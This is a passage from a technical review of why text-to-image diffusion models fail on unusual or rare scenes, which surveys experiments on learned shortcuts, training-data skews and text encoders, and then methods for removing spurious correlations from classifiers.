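FLUX could draw the wolf and the bat in daylight when a dog and a bird replaced them in the prompt for the first few steps, as described earlier. Huberman and colleagues automated this substitution in a method called Stage-Aware Prompting. A language model checks the prompt for a conflict and writes up to three prompts for successive stages of generation. For "a mother duck guards three rubber duckies", the first stage uses a prompt for three ducklings. This produces a suitable layout, and the original prompt then turns the ducklings into rubber ducks. The image model needs no retraining.

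Before testing the method, the researchers looked at attention maps, which show the parts of an image that each word influences. In pictures of a howling wolf, "howling" influenced the moon as well as the wolf's mouth. When they asked for a woman writing with a dart, "writing" influenced the area around her hand more strongly than "dart" did, and the model failed to replace the pen with a dart. This suggests how a familiar object might displace the requested one, but it doesn't show that reducing the influence of "writing" would correct the image.

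Three benchmarks measured the effect of switching prompts. GPT-4o scored each image from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescaled to run from 20 to 100. These are the scores for FLUX.1 dev:

| Prompts | Ordinary generation | Stage-Aware Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Whoops!, 500 scenes that defy common sense | 78.9 | 85.1 |
| Whoops-Hard, 100 difficult prompts from that set | 44.3 | 62.1 |
| ContraBench, 40 prompts with conflicting associations | 57.2 | 66.2 |
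| Simple prompts without a conflict | 93.5 | 93.1 |

People also judged the new images more accurate than FLUX's originals in 81% of comparisons. The researchers picked the Whoops-Hard prompts for their difficulty. If they judged difficulty from the same images that supplied the baseline, some of the gain of almost 18 points on those prompts would be luck. The gain of 6 points on the full set doesn't have this problem.

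FLUX could therefore draw many of the scenes without learning anything new. Its failures often come from the early layout rather than from gaps in what it has learned about how the objects look.

But the method also supplies information that the original prompt lacked, because the language model finds a familiar scene with the right arrangement and the image model only has to adapt it. This would help a model trained on too few unusual scenes, even if it had learned no misleading association. A researcher could separate the two explanations by applying the same method to prompts that are equally rare but have no strong competing scene. Those prompts should gain less if a learned association is the problem.

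Errors of style also give some evidence of learned associations. When Huberman and colleagues asked FLUX for a kangaroo delivering mail on a bicycle, it drew a cartoon, and for prompts like this it often did so even when they asked for a photorealistic image. Most pictures of such scenes in the training data are presumably drawings, so the model seems to have learned to associate fantastical scenes with a drawn style. The temporary prompts produced realistic images. A general lack of training examples would better explain a badly drawn kangaroo than a competent cartoon.

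Huberman and colleagues also sorted the remaining failures by cause. They attributed 63% to a poor choice of temporary prompt, 33% to limits of the image model and 3% to bad timing. They count the failure to show a man jumping into an empty swimming pool among the model's limits. The cause could equally be an association between pools and water that is too strong for the method to overcome, since nearly every picture of a swimming pool has water in it.

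### Strengthening the unusual part of a prompt

An earlier method, R2F, alternates between a rare description and a more common one during generation, for example "a bearded apple" and "a bearded person". It improved Stable Diffusion 3 by only one to two points on the three difficult benchmarks in the table above. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly small gain on RareBench, a set of prompts about objects with unusual attributes. The average score from a language-model judge rose from 73.6 to 75.1 across the benchmark's eight original categories, although scores fell in three of them.

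Jiang and colleagues propose a different remedy, CI-Diff, which works directly on the noise predictions of a diffusion model. Let ε(p) be the noise that the model predicts with prompt p, and ε(∅) the noise that it predicts with an empty prompt. Ordinary generation uses

ε(∅) + s[ε(p) − ε(∅)],

where s controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. CI-Diff adds another term,

r[ε(rare) − ε(common)].

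If the rare prompt is "a hairy octopus", the common one is "an octopus". Subtracting the common prompt's prediction from the rare prompt's should leave mainly the effect of "hairy", and r controls how much the method amplifies that effect. Because strong amplification distorts the object, the method also supplies the outline of an ordinary octopus for most of the generation process.

On the same eight categories, CI-Diff raised the average score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 79.1 to 88.4. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as removing a bias towards common knowledge, but their own control experiment points to a simpler explanation for part of the gain. They replaced the common prompt with an empty one, and the results still improved over the unmodified model. With an empty prompt, the two terms combine into

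ε(∅) + (s + r)[ε(rare) − ε(∅)],

which is ordinary generation with stronger guidance. An irrelevant prompt such as "a car" also helped. The properly matched common prompt worked best overall, so subtracting the ordinary object may have a benefit of its own. But a model could have trouble with hairy octopuses simply because it follows unusual adjectives too weakly, and amplifying the adjective would help regardless of why that happened.

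### Why a correlation with training data isn't enough

None of these studies changed a model's training data and measured the effect. Lovering and Pavlick compared relations that differ in many ways besides frequency. Captions about a dog chasing a ball are more common than the reverse because dogs chase balls in the real world. It is also less obvious what a ball chasing a dog should look like. Even a human illustrator might hesitate, and the low ratings could partly reflect that difficulty. Having people draw or describe the same scenes would show how much of the difficulty humans share.

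Caption counts are also an incomplete measure of a model's training. A photograph of a dog chasing a ball, captioned "fun in the park", would train the generator on that scene without adding to the count. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a model may also be good at drawing a hound chewing a stick because it was trained on many images of dogs biting bones. They counted only the captions used to train the image generator, but the text encoder may have learned associations from other data.

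CF-World and the sampling-time methods don't measure training frequencies. They rely on people's judgment of which scenes are familiar to a model, which is reasonable for water in a swimming pool but much less certain for a particular pair of objects. More detailed counts would help, but they couldn't rule out every other difference between common and rare scenes as the cause of the failures. To show that a correlation causes them, researchers have to train otherwise identical models on data in which only that correlation differs.

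## Experiments on models trained on known data, and on model internals

Researchers have mostly run this kind of experiment on small models and simple pictures, because few can afford to train a large text-to-image model twice. They decide which shapes, colours and positions occur together in the training set, leave some combinations out, and then have the trained model generate the missing ones. Several of these models take a short list of values instead of a caption, such as one for shape and one for colour, so a text encoder can't be the cause of their mistakes.

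### A grid with one missing cell

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on small pictures of red circles, blue circles and red triangles, then asked for a blue triangle. They also removed the word "red" from some descriptions of red triangles.

| | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | In training, as "red circle" | In training, as "red triangle" or just "triangle" |
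| Blue | In training, as "blue circle" | Never in training |

The model drew the blue triangle correctly when the descriptions were complete. As more descriptions omitted the colour, the triangle turned from blue to purple and then to red.

The models were trained on the same pictures, in which every triangle was red, but with different descriptions. So neither the lack of blue triangles nor the correlation between triangles and red in the pictures alone can explain why one model succeeded and another failed. The outcome depended on whether the descriptions accounted for the red. When they didn't, the model associated red with the word "triangle", and its errors tended towards red, as expected from a shortcut.

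A simple sum shows what the omission does. Let the colour of the drawn shape run from 0 (red) to 1 (blue), and suppose the model adds up contributions from the description: *a* for a circle with no colour word, *r* for "red", *b* for "blue", and *t* for having a triangle instead of a circle. With complete descriptions, the training pictures require

a + r = 0, a + b = 1, a + r + t = 0.

The first and third equations give t = 0, so the blue triangle's colour is a + b + t = 1, which is blue. If every triangle's description omits the colour, the third equation becomes a + t = 0, and the blue triangle's colour is 1 − a. Here *a* is the colour of a circle described without a colour. The training set contains no such description, so it doesn't determine *a*. A model could therefore fit every training picture perfectly and still draw the blue triangle in blue, purple or red.

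If only some descriptions omit the colour, both versions of the third equation apply. Together they force t = 0 and a = 0, so the answer is blue again. But Park and colleagues saw the colour drift at intermediate levels. A real network isn't limited to sums, but this suggests that training can miss the right rule even when the data still support it. Park and colleagues describe the drift with a formula in which the expected colour is 1 − 0.01α when α percent of the descriptions omit it. The mixture of red and blue is built into that formula, so it summarises the result without explaining it.

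Park and colleagues compare the triangles to strawberries. Strawberries in pictures are nearly always red, and a leading generator of the time drew a red strawberry when they asked for a yellow one. If captions seldom mention the colour because it is obvious, the generator is in the same position as the model whose captions said only "triangle". Fuller captions are therefore a natural remedy to try.

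Omitting the whole caption may also do harm. Developers often do this for some training examples so that the model also learns to generate images from an empty prompt, which ordinary guidance needs. An appendix to *Concept-TRAK* (2025) reports that this practice severely harmed a small generator's ability to combine shapes and colours in new ways. It gives no figures for the effect, and large models trained this way combine many things successfully.

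### Abilities that an ordinary prompt doesn't reach

A model that fails on a combination missing from its training data may still be able to draw it. When half the descriptions of red triangles omitted the colour, three of Park and colleagues' five training runs still failed on blue triangles after 2,000 steps. When the researchers exaggerated the blue in the request beyond the value used in training, the models drew blue triangles correctly every time after about 1,000 steps.

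Park and colleagues trained models on fully described images of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. With ordinary requests, some runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps and others never did. But from about 6,000 steps, every run produced small blue circles when the researchers exaggerated the colour in the request, or when they added the component for "blue" to the vectors inside the model. They call this a hidden capability, meaning that the model can produce the image before it does so in response to an ordinary request.

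An exaggerated request might work by offsetting a remaining bias towards red. If the model mixed the requested colour with red, asking for more blue would push the result over the classifier's boundary between red and blue. This is probably not the whole explanation, because neither method worked before about 6,000 steps and both then started working at about the same point.

The result partly carried over to CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs. Park and colleagues withheld pictures of women with hats from training. After 2 million training steps, the model still drew women without hats when asked for hats, but changing its internal vectors produced them. This resembles FLUX's success with the wolf and the bat in daylight after a temporary change of prompt. In both cases, the model could produce the missing image, but not from the ordinary input alone.

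### When a correlation does and doesn't mislead

An earlier experiment by much of the same group shows that a perfect correlation in the training set can be harmless. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) used objects that varied in size, color and shape, with two values for each property and so eight kinds of object. They trained a diffusion model on 5,000 pictures of four kinds: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. Around the 20th pass through the data, the model began to draw objects that differed in one property from a kind it had trained on, such as small blue circles. Around the 40th pass, it could also draw small blue triangles, which differed in at least two properties from every kind it had trained on.

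Until about the tenth pass, the model tended to draw everything in red, the most common colour in the training set. Someone who stopped training before then could easily conclude that the model had learned a lasting shortcut.

Part of the delay for harder combinations comes from how the researchers scored the images. They used trained classifiers to estimate the probabilities that shape, colour and size were right, then multiplied the three. A model that was 80% right on each would score 0.8³, or about 51%, so a steady improvement in one lagging property looks like a sudden gain in the overall score.

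Every small object in this training set was a red circle, so the word "small" perfectly predicted shape and colour. But the model didn't rely on the word, probably because the set also contained large red circles, which differed from the small ones only in size.

Okawa and colleagues then trained a model with small blue triangles in place of the small red circles. (The paper lists the blue circles in this set as small in one place, but its codes and the reported failure make sense only if they were large.) The small triangles now differed from every other class in at least two properties. When asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. The rule "draw a triangle if the request includes 'triangle' or 'small'" fits all four classes in this set, but not the small red circles in the earlier set.

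Neither training set contained small blue circles, but the first model could draw them while the second drew triangles. This is close to a decisive test for a shortcut, because the training sets had the same coverage of that object but different correlations.

Fine-tuning didn't repair the second model. Adding large blue triangles left the error in place, and adding small circles made the model lose earlier abilities. The first model, which had small red circles in its training data from the start, learned size properly. In another test, about ten pictures of large blue circles were enough for a model to learn to change colour. A few examples may be enough if they isolate the property and are present during the original training.

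### Measuring completeness and balance

The models described so far had two values for each property. In *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested spatial relations with 30 to 90 icons and written captions. Each picture showed one icon above another, with a caption such as "a cup is on top of a book" or "a book is at the bottom of a cup". They trained a diffusion model that used a small version of the language model T5 as its text encoder, then tested it on all the combinations they had left out of training.

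Their measure of completeness is the share of icons that appear at least once in a given position. Balance measures how evenly an icon is divided between the two positions. If it appears on top in a fraction p of its pictures, its balance is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

An icon that is on top half the time has a balance of 1. The balance is 0.47 for an icon that is on top nine times out of ten, and 0 for one that is always on top. The measures for the whole training set are averages over positions and icons.

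When the training set was complete and balanced, the models reached perfect accuracy on unseen combinations for every number of icons. When some icons never appeared in one of the positions, accuracy never reached 100%, and it stayed below 50% with the smaller sets of icons. Imbalance also lowered accuracy when there were few icons, but adding more icons largely compensated for it. The share of possible scenes in the training set poorly predicted accuracy, and some of the best training sets contained fewer distinct scenes than the worst ones.

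Chang and colleagues calculated the same measures for positions in the sentence. For example, an icon might appear equally often at the top and bottom of pictures but always be the subject of the caption. Such skews slowed learning, but nearly all the models eventually reached perfect or almost perfect accuracy. This is encouraging about how models handle reworded prompts, because a model could learn to handle an object in a grammatical role that the object never had in the training captions. However, the captions all followed one fixed pattern, which is far simpler than ordinary English.

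The researchers repeated the experiment with photographs of 15 household objects, placed to the left or right of each other. These are the results when they varied the positions in the picture and kept the share of possible scenes roughly constant:

| Completeness of the two positions | Balance | Share of possible scenes in training | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 50% | 63% | 47% | 18.75% |
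| 80% and 73% | 77% | 50% | 19.52% |
| 87% and 87% | 75% | 49% | 25.93% |
| 100% and 100% | 73% | 44% | 10.17% |
| 100% and 100% | 88% | 49% | 28.50% |
| 100% and 100% | 100% | 48% | 48.64% |

The fourth training set was complete but gave the worst result, although Chang and colleagues describe the trend as consistent. Accuracy rises with balance among the three complete sets. The comparison between complete and incomplete sets is less convincing, and the figures have no margins of error. Skewing the sentences instead of the pictures again had a smaller effect, with accuracies from 57% to 67%.

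In the paper's breakdown of generated photographs, 13.8% were correct and 41.9% showed the right objects in the wrong order. If the models had ordered the objects at random, these shares should have been about equal. The wrong order was three times as common, which suggests that the models put objects where they had usually appeared in training, or reproduced a familiar pair in its familiar order. The best model scored 48.64%, close to the 50% expected from a model that always drew the right objects but ordered them at random. Perfectly balanced training data may therefore have only removed the bias, without teaching the model to distinguish left from right. An error breakdown for each training set would show whether that happened.

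### Larger grids in 2026

In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) extended the method to scenes with several objects. In one test, each picture contained a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours, giving a grid of 100 colour pairs. The researchers withheld up to eight of the grid's diagonals, each containing ten pairs, from training. They kept every individual colour in the training set and kept the total number of pictures comparable. They built similar grids for colour and number, and for colour and relative position.

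The models got worse at drawing unseen pairs as more of the grid was missing. Colours of two objects were the easiest to recombine, followed by numbers and then spatial relations. Large models also did better on colours than on relations in the word-order tests.

Removing a diagonal both reduces coverage and strengthens correlations. With eight diagonals missing, each sphere colour appears with only two cube colours, so the sphere's colour predicts the cube's much better. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping the number of seen pairs fixed and changing how they are distributed, so that some colours have many partners and others have few.

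Jeong and colleagues also trained models on sets in which some colours, numbers or positions were much rarer than others, copying an imbalance found in LAION-2B. With small training sets, adding more objects to the scene reduced accuracy more than this imbalance did, so rarity alone seems to be a minor cause of failure in these tests, at least compared with crowded scenes. But the imbalance was in how often single properties appeared, not in which ones appeared together, so the result isn't evidence against learned shortcuts.

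Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, compared training sets that had many combinations and few pictures of each with sets that had few combinations and many pictures of each. Models trained on the more varied sets did better on unseen combinations. This agrees with Chang and colleagues' finding that more icons helped, and it explains why many more pictures of a familiar combination, such as yellow bananas, would add little.

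### Failures without a misleading cue

Models can also fail because part of a range is missing from the training data. Sethi and colleagues trained a model on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels and then asked for smaller and larger ones. The model was right 100% of the time on sizes in the training set, 96.8% on sizes in between, and 51.5% outside the range. Nothing in the training set tied the sizes outside the range to a wrong answer, so these errors seem to come from missing data. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 pictures within the range made no clear difference.

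Identical data can also produce models that follow different rules. The researchers trained ten models to draw arrows at angles between 45° and 315°, then tested them on the remaining angles. The models differed only in the random start of their training. Four had average errors below 2°, three had errors of 8° to 15°, and three had errors above 30° near 0°, the angle farthest from the training range. The training data allowed all of these outcomes, so a developer who tested only one trained model could overestimate or underestimate the effect of the data.

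How the input is encoded also matters. With a simple linear encoding of the requested size, 51.5% of circles outside the range were correct. With two encodings that are standard for the positions of words in a sentence, 7.1% and 9.9% were correct. The pictures were the same, so a mismatch in the encoding alone can make a model brittle.

Compressing the pictures had a similar effect. When the generator worked on a compressed version of each image instead of its pixels, accuracy outside the size range fell to 7.1%. The small number of image tokens was part of the problem, since increasing it from 16 to 64 raised accuracy to 36.1%. DALL·E also worked with compressed images, so this result makes it more plausible that its tokeniser contributed to its trouble with inverted puzzles. But Sethi and colleagues tested sizes, not colour inversion, and used a different compression method.

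### From small pictures to models trained on the web

Okawa and colleagues compare their small models to laboratory mice and warn against applying the results directly to large generators. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) similarly objects that such studies are often small and use category labels where real systems use text. Chang and colleagues partly address the objection about labels by using captions and a pretrained text encoder in their experiments.

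Web data contain the kinds of skew that caused failures in the small models. Chang and colleagues applied their measures to captions that describe where things are. In a dataset of relations taken from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with detailed annotations, balance in the pictures was 93% for left and right but 49% for top and bottom. In Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, it was 36% for top and bottom. The vertical imbalance is unsurprising, since gravity makes some arrangements more common than others, such as a person on a chair rather than under it. Neither dataset matches what a current generator trains on, but gravity also affects how things are arranged in web photographs.

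Counting also remained unreliable in a larger generator, Stable Diffusion 3, after Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned it. Sethi and colleagues asked eight pretrained text-to-image models for shapes of a given size, position, angle and number. None followed the requested size, and the best one drew the right number 58% of the time. These tests confirm the weaknesses but can't trace them to the training data, because the researchers didn't control that data.

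The small experiments are good evidence that omitted properties and skewed combinations can cause brittleness, but they don't show what share of a large model's failures has this cause. The exact thresholds won't apply to large models either, because training data with billions of images contain far more distinct combinations. That variety should help, but some objects still almost always appear in one colour or position.

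### How a text encoder can lose word order

The models of Okawa, Park and their colleagues made mistakes without any text input, but in a full text-to-image system the text encoder can cause further problems. As noted earlier, CLIP can usually match a picture to its caption without using word order, so learning word order can reduce its training loss only slightly. For one picture, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that CLIP assigns to the right caption in a batch.

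Suppose the picture shows a dog chasing a ball. Few batches will also contain a caption about a ball chasing a dog, so recognising the words "dog" and "ball" may already raise p to 0.99. The loss is then about 0.01, and learning who chases whom can't reduce it by more than that unless the batch contains captions that differ only in word order.

Chang and colleagues tested several encoders directly. They gave each one captions such as "a book is on top of a cup", then trained a small classifier to tell from each noun's vector whether the object was at the top or bottom. They trained the classifier on 170 nouns and tested it on 30 others. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

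| Text encoder | Accuracy on new nouns |
|---|---|
| CLIP, two sizes | 74.2–74.6% |
| T5, small | 93.1–96.7% |
| T5, largest version tested | 99.3–99.8% |
| VLC, a vision-language model | 96.0–99.8% |

Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that CLIP treats text like a bag of words, but CLIP's score has a simpler explanation. Its text encoder processes words from left to right, so the vector for "book" can't contain the relation that follows it, while the vector for "cup" can. A classifier that guessed at the first noun and was always right about the second would score 75%, and none of the CLIP classifiers scored higher than that, even on the training captions. CLIP may therefore retain the relation, but only in the vectors for words that come after it.

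This would still make the generator's task harder, because the generator would have to combine information from several vectors. When Chang and colleagues trained otherwise identical generators, those with CLIP consistently did worse than those with the small T5. The weakness seen in the test doesn't extend to T5 or VLC, so it is a poor explanation for failures in newer systems that use language models as encoders.

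A good text encoder does not prevent shortcuts either. The icon models used T5, which distinguishes the two positions almost perfectly, but they still failed when the pictures were incomplete. The problem must have arisen later, when the models learned to connect the text vectors to positions in the image.

### Meanings that spread to the wrong object

Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, found that a word in a prompt could affect an unrelated object. When asked for a fish and a gold ingot, DALL·E 2 drew a golden fish in all 12 images. When they removed "gold" from the prompt, it drew no golden fish.

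For six prompts of this kind, the unwanted property appeared in 97.2% of images, compared with 15.2% for slightly altered control prompts. In another ten prompts, the name of one object changed a different object, as when a zebra next to a street produced a pedestrian crossing. This happened in 92.5% of images, compared with 6.6% for the controls. When a word had two meanings, the images often showed both. "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" produced both an animal and a baseball bat in 11 of 12 images.

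Some of the controls are close to trivial rewordings, which makes them useful evidence about brittleness:

| Original prompt | Reworded prompt | Unwanted property, original | Unwanted property, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seal is opening a letter | A large water mammal is opening a letter | 10 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| A person jaywalking and a bird | A person crossing the street unlawfully and a bird | 11 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
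| A cross and a sidewalk | A crucifix and a sidewalk | 10 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

Sampling noise can't plausibly explain these differences. A general lack of examples wouldn't explain why the errors were of a specific kind, such as a sealed letter. The model had evidently learned to associate a word with a second meaning, and it used that association even when the sentence called for the first meaning.

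The association sometimes persisted even when the prompt didn't contain the word "crane". For example, "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" produced both the bird and the machine. The connection must therefore have existed at the level of meaning too, so a paraphrase that avoids an ambiguous word may not remove the association.

Rassin and colleagues wrote the prompts by hand to bring out the effect, so the percentages don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. The researchers leave open whether the encoder or the generator was responsible, but they report that the developers of DALL·E 2 suspected CLIP's vectors, which don't explicitly tie properties to objects. The problem was rarer in the weaker models of the time. They suggest that Stable Diffusion had it less often partly because it used less of the prompt, so a better model can look more brittle on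 this test. They tested models from 2022, so their results don't show how current ones behave.

### Concepts that go missing from generated images

Hand-written prompts reveal only the failures that someone thinks to look for. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for failures automatically. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a large web dataset, and used the captions to generate matching images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They then compared what appeared in the real and generated images.

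They first converted every picture into features with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. A sparse autoencoder then expressed these features as a combination of a few active concepts from a dictionary of 32,000. It learned the dictionary from data, so nobody had to decide in advance what to look for. For each concept k, the researchers calculated

δ(k) = σ(average activation in generated images − average activation in real images),

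where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 means that the concept is equally strong in both sets. They counted a concept as suppressed below 0.1 and as exaggerated above 0.9.

All four generators suppressed some concepts more strongly than they exaggerated others. The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the blank white areas of documents, and the exaggerated ones included wooden backgrounds, palm trees and dark shadows under animals. None of the models reproduced the solid white of a document even when the caption mentioned it. The two versions of Stable Diffusion had very similar profiles, with a correlation of 0.82, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated with PixArt at only 0.41 and with Kandinsky at 0.46. According to the paper, all four models had trained on LAION-5B, so the profiles must depend on differences in the models or their training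 as well as on the shared data.

This method uses only the finished images, not the generators' internals, so it can show that bird feeders are missing but not whether the text encoder, the generator or a vague caption is responsible. It also depends on DINOv2, so it will miss concepts that DINOv2 represents badly.

Bohacek and colleagues found that rare concepts tended to show the largest discrepancies, particularly when the models suppressed them. This favours thin coverage over a learned shortcut as the explanation for at least some of the missing concepts. However, they counted frequency in the same 10,000 images they used for the comparison, so the estimates for the rarest concepts are based on very few images. We also can't tell from frequency which other concepts compete with a missing one.

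## Can shortcuts be removed without labelling properties? Theory and classifier experiments

If developers knew the colour, background and pose in every training picture, they could rebalance the data so that none of these properties predicted another. But labelling billions of images by hand is impractical, and developers would first have to guess which properties matter. Most attempts to remove shortcuts without such labels concern classifiers, whose wrong answers are easy to identify.

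### Two rules that fit the same data

In Geirhos and colleagues' experiment with stars and moons, every star in the training set was at the top right or bottom left. A rule about shape and a rule about location both fit that set perfectly, so the developer has to add something to favour one of them.

Developers can apply a known transformation, such as moving the shapes around while keeping their labels. They have to know that location doesn't matter, but nobody has to record where each shape was. A few counterexamples, such as a star at the top left, would also rule out the location rule. Using several data sources can help if location and label are more strongly correlated in some than in others, because a cue whose reliability varies between sources probably doesn't define the shape.

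The developer can also assume that the shortcut is the simpler rule, and so distrust whatever a network learns first. Training already favours simple rules, which is why the network here learned location, the wrong rule.

### When nobody knows which source a picture came from

In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) studied data pooled from several sources with no record of each example's source. They count a property as the right cue if it directly causes the label. They prove that inputs and labels alone aren't enough to identify the right cues, because the same data could have come from a different process in which a misleading cue is one of the label's true causes.

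Their example uses two features, the shape and colour of a handwritten digit, and a label that is 0 or 1. In the pooled data, the features match the label this often:

| | Colour matches | Colour doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Shape matches | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| Shape doesn't match | 21.25% | 3.75% |

Suppose that shape determines the label with 75% reliability in two equally large sources, while colour matches the label 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. Pooling them gives this table. The same table results if colour determines the label with 85% reliability in both sources, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Anyone who knows which source each example came from can check which cue is equally reliable in both, but this can't be determined from the pooled data alone.

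Lin and colleagues built both datasets and tested the trained models on new digits where the misleading cue matched the label only 10% of the time. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Training method | Sources known | Shape is the right cue | Colour is the right cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure, which emphasises a biased model's errors | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
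| EIIL, which guesses the sources using a first model | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation, which seeks a rule that works in every source | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Each method that lacked the sources did well on one dataset and badly on the other. Such methods could still work on real photographs, where shape is often a better guide than colour, but their success depends on an assumption of that kind, which can't be confirmed from the data.

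Lin and colleagues also worked out what extra information their own method needs. Let Y be the label, V the right cue, S a misleading cue and G a grouping of the examples based on the extra information. With H for the uncertainty that remains (entropy), the conditions are

H(Y | V, G) = H(Y | V) for every such grouping,

H(Y | S, G) < H(Y | S) for at least one.

So the group must add no information about the label beyond what the right cue gives, and the misleading cue must be more reliable in some groups than in others. A grouping that the method can compute freely from the inputs and labels breaks the first condition.

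Dates and places sometimes meet both conditions and are free to collect. In a test on recognising types of land cover in Africa after training on other continents, latitude and longitude raised accuracy from 58.3% to 66.1%, but EIIL reached 64.8% without them, so location added little. Extra information helped much more with recognising smiles in CelebA, where seven annotations of each face, such as glasses and hair colour, raised accuracy on the worst group from 47.6% to 67.3%. This avoided labelling gender, the misleading cue, but still required labels for other properties.

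For text-to-image data, the web address of each picture is an obvious candidate. It could expose a correlation found only on some sites, such as a photographer's signature on every waterbird. But it wouldn't reveal that bananas can be another colour, because they are yellow on nearly every site.

### Separating properties without any labels

A model might instead discover properties such as brightness and size by itself and store each in its own component, so developers could vary one at a time. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible in general without assumptions about both the model and the data. Their theorem applies when the model sees only the pictures, and the pictures vary in two or more continuous, statistically independent properties.

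Suppose brightness *a* and size *b* are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Now define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

*u* and *v* are also independent and follow the same distribution, and anyone can recover *a* and *b* from them. A model that stored *u* and *v* could therefore reproduce the same pictures as one that stored brightness and size. But changing *u* would change both brightness and size, and no number of unlabelled pictures would reveal the problem. The properties in this example are uncorrelated, but Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result when they are correlated.

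They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the properties. The method and its main setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start. They found no reliable way to pick the good models without labels. Settings that had worked on another dataset matched or beat a random choice only 59% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

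A text-to-image model has more information to learn from, because captions describe some of the properties. The caption "a green banana" labels the colour, for example, although only some writers mention it. The theorem is therefore most relevant to properties that captions leave out. A model can also mix brightness and size in its internal components and still draw both correctly, so this mixing doesn't necessarily mean that it has learned a shortcut.

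### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, put the distrust of early learning into practice. They train a classifier in the ordinary way but stop it early, then list the training examples it gets wrong. They train a second classifier on the same data with those errors repeated λ times, which minimises

λ × (loss on the errors) + (loss on everything else).

In Waterbirds, one of their four datasets, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A first model that relies on the background will misclassify many waterbirds on land, so repeating its errors in the second model's training data adds examples that break the correlation. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training pictures but 19.1% of the errors. When Liu and colleagues replaced each error with a random picture from the same group, the result hardly changed. The method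 therefore seems to work by finding the right groups rather than particularly informative pictures within them.

The standard measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among groups of test pictures that share a class and a property, such as waterbirds on land. The other image task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where blond men are rare. The table includes group DRO, which uses property labels for every training picture to reduce the loss on whichever group has the highest loss.

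| Training method | Property labels used | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Validation set | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Just Train Twice | None | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% |

With a labelled validation set, training twice recovered most of the benefit of labelling everything, although average accuracy fell by 4 points on Waterbirds and almost 8 on CelebA. The benefit disappeared without those labels. Liu and colleagues had to choose when to stop training the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it misclassified, and the settings with the best average accuracy gave poor results for the worst group.

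The labelled set can be small. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled pictures gave 86.9%, but half as many gave 76.0%. On CelebA, 993 were enough. Labelling so few pictures takes far less work than labelling a training set, but someone still has to suspect the background before labelling it.

Mislabelled examples are another difficulty. A landbird labelled as a waterbird also looks like an error of the first model, so training twice would repeat the labelling mistake. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore avoids using errors and gives more weight to training pictures that resemble a small reference set from the rare groups, comparing only pictures of the same class. This method needs no first classifier, but it needs property labels for the reference set.

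### Choosing the final model without property labels

Some methods that train without property labels still depend on them for selecting the final model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used worst-group accuracy to select the final version of every method it compared, including those designed to work without such labels. Very small validation sets are also risky. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) attributes erratic results to having only two validation examples per minority group, which means a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

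Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) report good results in *SAGE* without using property labels at any stage. They use a pretrained image encoder to sort each class into clusters of similar pictures, which often share a background or another misleading cue. They then fine-tune Stable Diffusion with a new word for each cluster, generate extra training pictures mainly for the small clusters, and retrain the classifier's last layer on a synthetic set that represents the clusters equally.

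Worst-group accuracy was 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA, compared with 73.2% and 44.6% for ordinary training. A method that retrains the last layer with real property labels reached 92.9% and 88.3%. The gap is small, so this is the best evidence here that shortcuts can be removed from a classifier without property labels. But the missing information came from two models trained on much larger datasets. Stable Diffusion must already be able to draw a waterbird on land. If the generator has the shortcut, its pictures may not contain the counterexamples needed to remove it.

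### Ensembles that have to disagree

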